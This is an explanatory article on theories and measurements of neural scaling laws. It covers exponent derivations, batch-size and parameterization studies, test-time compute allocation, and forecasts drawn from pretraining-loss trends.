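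A model with unlimited data but only P features captures roughly P directions and leaves a tail of about P^(-a), so data and parameters share one exponent. Bahri and colleagues call this a duality, because swapping training points for features turns one formula for the loss into the other. The duality also held away from the limit when they trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained image network. The loss on CIFAR-10 followed the same curve whether they varied the number of features or the number of examples.

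A classical result on smooth functions connects the kernel calculation to the manifold. If a kernel on a d-dimensional manifold can be differentiated t times, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(-(1+t/d)). If they fall no faster than this, then a = t/d, so the exponent is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

The theory's weak point is its assumption that the target depends about equally on all features. When Bahri and colleagues used real image labels, this held only for the best-performing infinite-width kernel and for features taken from a trained network. Models with fixed features had much smaller exponents on real labels than on synthetic ones. A kernel's eigenvalues alone therefore do not determine how fast it learns a real task, which may partly explain the gap that Vyas and colleagues later measured between kernels and networks.

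### How the predictions fared

In the cleanest test, a randomly initialised "teacher" network labelled random inputs with between two and nine dimensions, and a "student" network learned from those labels. The measured exponents for both data and parameters stayed close to 4/d. In this range 4/d falls from 2 to 0.44, well above the exponents typical of practical networks.

On standard image datasets, where d has to be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, Bahri and colleagues found the relationship "less clear". The theory did better on qualitative predictions. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the loss but had no visible effect on the exponent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent. Both results make sense if the exponent reflects the geometry of the inputs, because noise alters that geometry and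 relabelling does not. The exponent also rose, up to a point, as they widened a residual network, while depth had only a mild effect. The simple manifold argument assumes a model large enough that its size does not matter, so it does not describe the narrower networks.

Bahri and colleagues measured variance-limited exponents close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and loss functions, but under unusual conditions. To test data scaling, they trained networks with only about 1,000 parameters on far larger datasets. To test width, they trained networks up to 11,585 units wide on 100 examples for 100 to 500 steps, and subtracted the loss of each network's linearised version.

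The abstract of the journal version, *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024), calls the contribution a "taxonomy" and adds that different mechanisms can drive improvements in loss. The taxonomy is the stronger part of the work, because a researcher who identifies which quantity is scarce knows what kind of improvement to expect, even if the exact exponent cannot be calculated from the manifold dimension.

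### Is the variance-limited exponent universal?

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan rederived many of these results for linear models in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024). They object that the four cases are often described as if variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling were different regimes. Both occur in every model, they argue, because the loss scales with a resolution-limited exponent in the bottleneck quantity and a variance-limited exponent in the more plentiful one. They use "regime" only for the further details of the data and model that determine the resolution-limited exponent.

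This is partly a dispute about words, but they also found cases that the original division misses. A model can have far more parameters than examples and still improve more slowly with data than an infinite model would, because the randomness of its finite set of features dominates the error. This can begin even before the number of examples reaches the model's width. They showed, too, that finite-width corrections can have exponents other than 1 if the model's random weights have an uneven structure.

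The exponent for width also depends on training time. According to *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024), theory predicts corrections proportional to one over the width early in training, whether or not the network learns features. After long training, the exponents are different and depend on the task, and the paper gives examples from CIFAR-5M and Wikipedia text. The width experiments of Bahri and colleagues lasted at most 500 steps, so they probably measured the early behaviour. The exponent of 1 is best read as describing small departures from the infinite-width limit, and a long-trained network of practical width may be too far from that limit for it to apply.

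### Rival explanations

In several later theories, a model still works through a long list of things to learn, but the items on the list are different. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) stays close to the kernel account. In its model, the loss follows a power law because the spectrum of the data does, and nonlinear features extend the power law in the spectrum. Real data have a finite spectrum, so the improvement eventually levels off.

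*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) proposed that networks learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with the ones they use most often. If the i-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to i^(-(1+a)), a network that has learned the first n skills still fails on the rest, and its loss is proportional to n^(-a). This is the same tail sum as in the kernel calculation, with skills in place of eigenvalues, and it doesn't require a smooth manifold. The two explanations may be compatible, since Brill derived both from a single model in which data points link up at random into clusters.

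A tail sum only gives a power law if the frequencies or eigenvalues already follow one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes how a power law can arise without this requirement. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to compress and reconstruct data made from up to 10,240 features, and used weight decay to control the amount of overlap. With little superposition, the model kept the most common features and dropped the others, and its loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

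With strong superposition, the model represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, their squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the dimension halves the loss. This relation held for a wide range of feature frequencies, though the exponent rose above 1 when the frequencies fell very steeply. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and an exponent close to 1. The toy model has no transformer layers (the main components of a language model), so it can account only for the part of the loss that comes from imperfect representation.

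Their exponent equals the variance-limited exponent for width, but it comes from crowding in a finite network rather than random fluctuations around an infinite one. Measuring an exponent of 1 therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, removed power laws from the data. They linked about 8,000 nodes at random with roughly 50,000 connections, generated random walks along the links, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Counting how often each step occurs would give a data exponent of 1, which Barkeshli and colleagues identify as the variance-limited case. The transformers' data exponent was smaller, and neither a smooth manifold nor a list of skills with power-law frequencies is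 an obvious explanation.

They then trained models on text generated by progressively simpler language models. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that a fit that ignores the irreducible unpredictability of text can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Exponents from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

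### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to calculate an exponent for natural language in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance for language models, which learn features as they train. Their theory starts from two measurable properties of text, which language models read as tokens (words or parts of words). The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(-β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor as n^(-γ).

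A model can only use a correlation that stands out from sampling noise, and with D training tokens that noise is about D^(-1/2). Setting n^(-β) equal to D^(-1/2) gives the longest useful context:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its remaining loss depends mainly on what lies beyond it. Substituting n* into the second law gives

excess loss ∝ D^(-γ/(2β))

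For TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, giving a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, giving 0.141. At these exponents, halving the excess loss would take about 42 times as much data for the stories and 136 times as much for the articles. The loss curves of transformers trained from scratch were consistent with both predictions. The curves for different context lengths also mostly lined up after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

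This is better evidence than a fitted curve, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust the exponent to match the loss as data increased. However, they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained language models rather than from text alone, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. Several architectures gave consistent values, but the margin of error for WikiText is wide, at ±0.025. The useful context in their experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

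Simon and colleagues counted this as progress but concluded that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents across realistic settings, which they regard as the decisive test of any theory of scaling. They also note that observed exponents do not look like the simple fractions that elementary arguments about dimension might suggest, and that the architecture and the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) may affect them as well as the data. The manifold theory can fit almost any exponent if d is chosen to match, so testing it requires an independent measurement of d. On real images, that measurement did not clearly predict the exponent. Forecasts that extrapolate scaling laws therefore still depend on measured exponents.

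## How has the work affected compute allocation and AI forecasting?

A laboratory planning a training run has to divide up a limited amount of computation. It can build a larger model, train it for more steps or process more examples in each step. It can also save some computation for when the finished model answers questions. Lee co-wrote papers on several of these choices, and these papers rely more on measurement than the kernel papers did.

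### When larger batches stop saving steps

Gradient descent usually estimates the slope of the loss from a batch, a random sample of the training examples. Many processors can work on a batch at once, so with enough hardware a large batch takes about as long as a small one. A large batch also gives a less noisy estimate, so training may need fewer steps. By 2018 researchers disagreed about how much larger batches could speed up training and whether they produced worse models.

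In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), Christopher Shallue, Lee and colleagues trained 168,160 models to measure how batch size affects the number of steps needed to reach a fixed error on held-out data. Shallue and Lee contributed equally. The group studied 35 combinations of dataset, model and training algorithm, and retuned the learning rate at every batch size, usually with 100 trials. Many earlier studies had tuned it at one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the rest, which can make the other sizes look worse than they are.

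In every case, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of training steps, then saved less, and eventually saved nothing. The batch size at which the savings ran out varied greatly. On the same images, a 50-layer residual network could use much larger batches than VGG-11. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, extended the range of useful batch sizes but made no difference at small ones. Width had no consistent effect: it hardly mattered for simple networks on MNIST, but narrower transformers could use larger batches than wider ones. The best learning rate did not follow any simple rule, such as growing in proportion to the batch size.

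Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily harm a model. They traced much of the earlier disagreement to how studies tuned their models and set their training budgets. If a study fixes the number of passes through the data, training with a larger batch takes fewer steps, and it can match the results of a smaller batch only while doubling the batch size still halves the number of steps needed.

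### Batch size in the first language-model scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, needed a theory of batch size because they had trained most of their models at a single one, about half a million tokens. They used a formula from a 2018 paper by Sam McCandlish and co-authors. If training reaches a given loss in S steps after processing E examples, then

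(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. For example, if S_min is 10,000 and E_min is 10 million, the critical batch size is 1,000.

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
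| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the steps by more than four-fifths and less than doubles the computation. Increasing it again to 10,000 cuts the remaining steps by a little under half but takes 5.5 times as much computation.

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size roughly doubled with every 13% fall in loss and did not depend directly on model size. They used this to estimate how much computation each run would have needed at an efficient batch size, and concluded that a laboratory with ten times as much computation should make its model about 5.4 times larger and its batches 1.7 times larger, and train for only 7% more steps. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind superseded this advice when they found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

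The claim about model size is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 experiments, where transformers of different widths had different limits at the same target error. Kaplan's group had checked the claim on two models, with a different optimiser, so it may not hold generally. Later work ties the critical batch size mainly to the amount of data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule in which the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47, so a hundred times more data supports batches almost nine times larger. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) describes a theoretical model that reproduces this behaviour, but only for least-squares problems in the infinite-width limit.

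Lee's papers played a small part in the 2020 scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues credit the batch-size theory to McCandlish and cite the Shallue paper as further reading. They cite the original NTK paper and the 2019 linearisation paper by Lee's group when suggesting that large-width expansions "may provide a useful framework" for some of their results. In an appendix, they say they have no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

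In 2020, Kaplan's group chose a formula for the joint effect of parameters and data that can be expanded in powers of 1/D when the dataset size D is very large, because they expected overfitting to shrink in proportion to 1/D. They called this idea speculative and cited other work on overfitting to support it. A year later, Bahri, Kaplan, Lee and their co-authors based variance-limited scaling on the same idea.

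### Tuning a small model to set up a large one

Trying a dozen learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so laboratories want settings they can find on a small model and reuse. The theory of wide networks bears on this through the choice of parameterization. Yang, Hu and their co-authors had presented muP as the one parameterization that allows such reuse. Everett, Xiao and colleagues tested that claim in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). Lee was the tenth of the paper's eleven authors, who also included Xiao, Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Pennington from the kernel papers.

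Their analysis depends on alignment, meaning how closely a layer's weights line up with its inputs, not alignment in the AI safety sense. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n products of weights and inputs. The sum grows as √n when the weights are unrelated to the inputs, because the products largely cancel, but as n when training has lined the weights up with the inputs, because the products reinforce each other. At a width of 10,000, the two cases differ by a factor of 100. The learning rate has to shrink with width to keep the outputs stable, and how fast depends on which case applies.

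The theory behind muP assumes that the last layer's initial weights become fully aligned with the changes in the layer below. Under that assumption, a network in the standard or NTK parameterization cannot learn features at infinite width, whatever its learning rates. Everett and colleagues measured alignment during training and found that it was mostly intermediate and changed a great deal. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, under which all four parameterizations they studied can learn features if each type of layer has its own learning rate. The division between lazy and feature-learning limits therefore depends partly on an assumption that real transformers may not satisfy during training.

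For the standard parameterization, their rule keeps the learning rate of the embedding layer (which converts tokens into lists of numbers) fixed and scales the other rates in inverse proportion to the width, so a model four times as wide uses a quarter of those rates. The rule is for Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the typical size of its gradients. The scaling exponents come from theory, and the constant multiplier for each type of layer comes from experiments on a small model.

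The group trained tens of thousands of transformers with three optimisers, at fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384. The largest had 26.8 billion parameters. The mean-field parameterization is closely related to muP.

| Parameterization | One rate for all layers | Separate rates | Separate rates and tuned multipliers | The same, with rates that assume no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 | 2.575 |
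| NTK | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 | 2.581 |
| muP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 | 2.590 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 | 2.638 |

An earlier comparison favoured muP, but it gave muP separate learning rates and tuned multipliers while the standard parameterization had a single learning rate. The table reproduces that result, with 2.599 for muP against 2.625 for the standard parameterization. When both are tuned the same way, the standard parameterization does better. With tuned multipliers, a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters even outperformed the muP model with 26.8 billion. The best base learning rate barely changed with width for the standard, NTK and muP networks, so muP is not the only parameterization that lets researchers tune the learning rate on small models and reuse it on large ones.

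In exact arithmetic, and with matching learning rates, the standard and NTK parameterizations are equivalent, as are muP and mean-field. Everett and colleagues traced much of the observed difference within each pair to a tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In wide networks, some gradients become so small that this constant outweighs them. After the researchers fixed this, equivalent parameterizations gave very similar losses.

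The recommended rule is less general than the main result suggests. A version of Adam that also scales each step to the size of the existing weights reached a loss of 2.566 in the NTK parameterization, slightly better than anything in the table, with learning rates that did not change with width. All the main runs lasted 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens, so the largest model was trained on roughly one token for every four parameters. In practice, a model of that size would need far more data, and longer, more realistic runs suggested that the learning rates should fall faster with width. Some failures might also appear only at larger scale, though Mitchell Wortsman and co-authors showed in 2023 that small models trained at high learning rates can reproduce instabilities seen in large ones.

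### Spending computation on the answer

A trained model can also use more computation on each question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and two colleagues (2024) studied how best to allocate this extra computation and when it can replace a larger model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* model and 500 test questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

Snell and colleagues compared two methods against a baseline of best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N separate answers and a second model, the verifier, picks the one it rates highest. The first method uses a verifier that scores every step of a solution, so the search can drop weak partial solutions early and extend the promising ones. The second uses a model trained to revise its own earlier attempts. That model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the group still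 had to select the best answer from each chain of revisions.

The better method depended on how hard the question was for the model. On easy questions, more searching lowered accuracy because the search found answers that exploited flaws in the verifier. More searching helped on harder questions, but nothing helped much on the hardest. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt is often nearly right. Harder questions needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts.

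The group therefore sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and chose the best strategy for each level. With revisions, this approach used 64 answers and beat best-of-N with 256. With search, it used 16 answers and nearly matched best-of-N with 64. In the abstract they describe the reduction in compute as more than fourfold, but the detailed results support "up to" fourfold. They also left out the compute needed to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question, eight times the largest number in the revision comparison. A deployed system would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

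For the comparison with a model about 14 times larger, they held total computation equal. Suppose pretraining the small model costs X and answering all the expected questions once costs Y. The large model costs about 14(X + Y). After paying for its own pretraining, the small model has this much left for answers, as a multiple of Y:

14 + 13 × (X / Y)

If pretraining takes ten times as much compute as expected use, the small model can use 144 times its usual compute on each question and still match the large model's total. If pretraining takes a tenth as much compute as expected use, the small model can use only about 15 times its usual compute. When expected use was light, the small model did better on easy and intermediate questions and on some hard ones. When expected use was heavy, it did better only on the easier questions. The large model answered each question once, with no extra test-time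 compute.

This budget includes computation but not waiting time. With enough hardware, 64 independent answers take about as long as one, but 64 successive revisions take about 64 times as long, so the most efficient strategy may be too slow for someone waiting for a reply. Shallue's group had faced the same trade-off in training, where a larger batch can use more computation and still finish sooner.

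Snell and colleagues' method uses nothing from the theory of infinite networks. They found the best strategy for each level of difficulty by trying the options, without solving a limiting case or predicting an exponent. But as in the batch-size study, they fixed the budget and measured the results of each way of using it.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, have since overtaken the specific techniques. They are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, so one model can try, check and revise without a separate system for each. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, found that progress on all but one of the measures it examined sped up around the time these models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also points out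 that test-time compute, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all expanded within the same few months. The speed-up therefore can't be credited to test-time compute alone.

### From scaling laws to forecasts

Forecasters can turn a scaling law into a forecast by assuming how fast computation will grow. The calculation uses the measured exponent and doesn't depend on what explains it, so Lee's theoretical papers can matter to the field's understanding of scaling without being used in the forecasts. The theory would become useful to forecasters if they could use it to predict when an exponent is about to change.

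Kaplan and colleagues found this problem in their own extrapolation. Their recommended allocation increased the data so slowly that the loss they predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The two predictions crossed at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must fail by then, and speculated that the crossing might mark the best performance transformers could reach. The allocation rule that produced the crossing turned out to be wrong. Leading models now train on many trillions of tokens, and their loss is still falling.

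Recent data from OpenAI show another limit of fixed exponents. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for common safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain analysed 13 of these models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

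Steady growth in computation along a power law with a fixed exponent can't produce the change in the data, because the fall in loss gradually slows when computation grows by the same factor every year. To make the loss fall seven times faster from the same level, that factor would have to be raised to the seventh power. A company that had been tripling its training computation every year would need to multiply it by about 2,200 a year.

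METR's chart plots loss against release date, whereas a scaling law relates loss to parameters, data or computation, so the chart doesn't show that the exponent changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment by a pseudonymous forum user, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released its accumulated research improvements together and caught up on unused computing capacity. If so, progress was unusually slow in the first period, and the later speed-up was partly a rebound. This fits the timing, but gw presents it as the default explanation, not as established fact. The test data also come from OpenAI's own code, so a shift towards code in the training data could lower this loss more than it improves the models in general.

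Better data and training methods can also move the whole curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. They used fairly easy benchmarks and modest computation, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. But a forecaster who fitted a curve to the 2019 data and design would have missed both gains, even with the right exponent.

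Anthropic published its own loss curve in December 2026. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in using loss to set limits on development. Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which gave reasoning models much of their ability. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed the acceleration in Epoch AI's other measures in 2024 and 2025, when the loss in OpenAI's data was still falling slowly.
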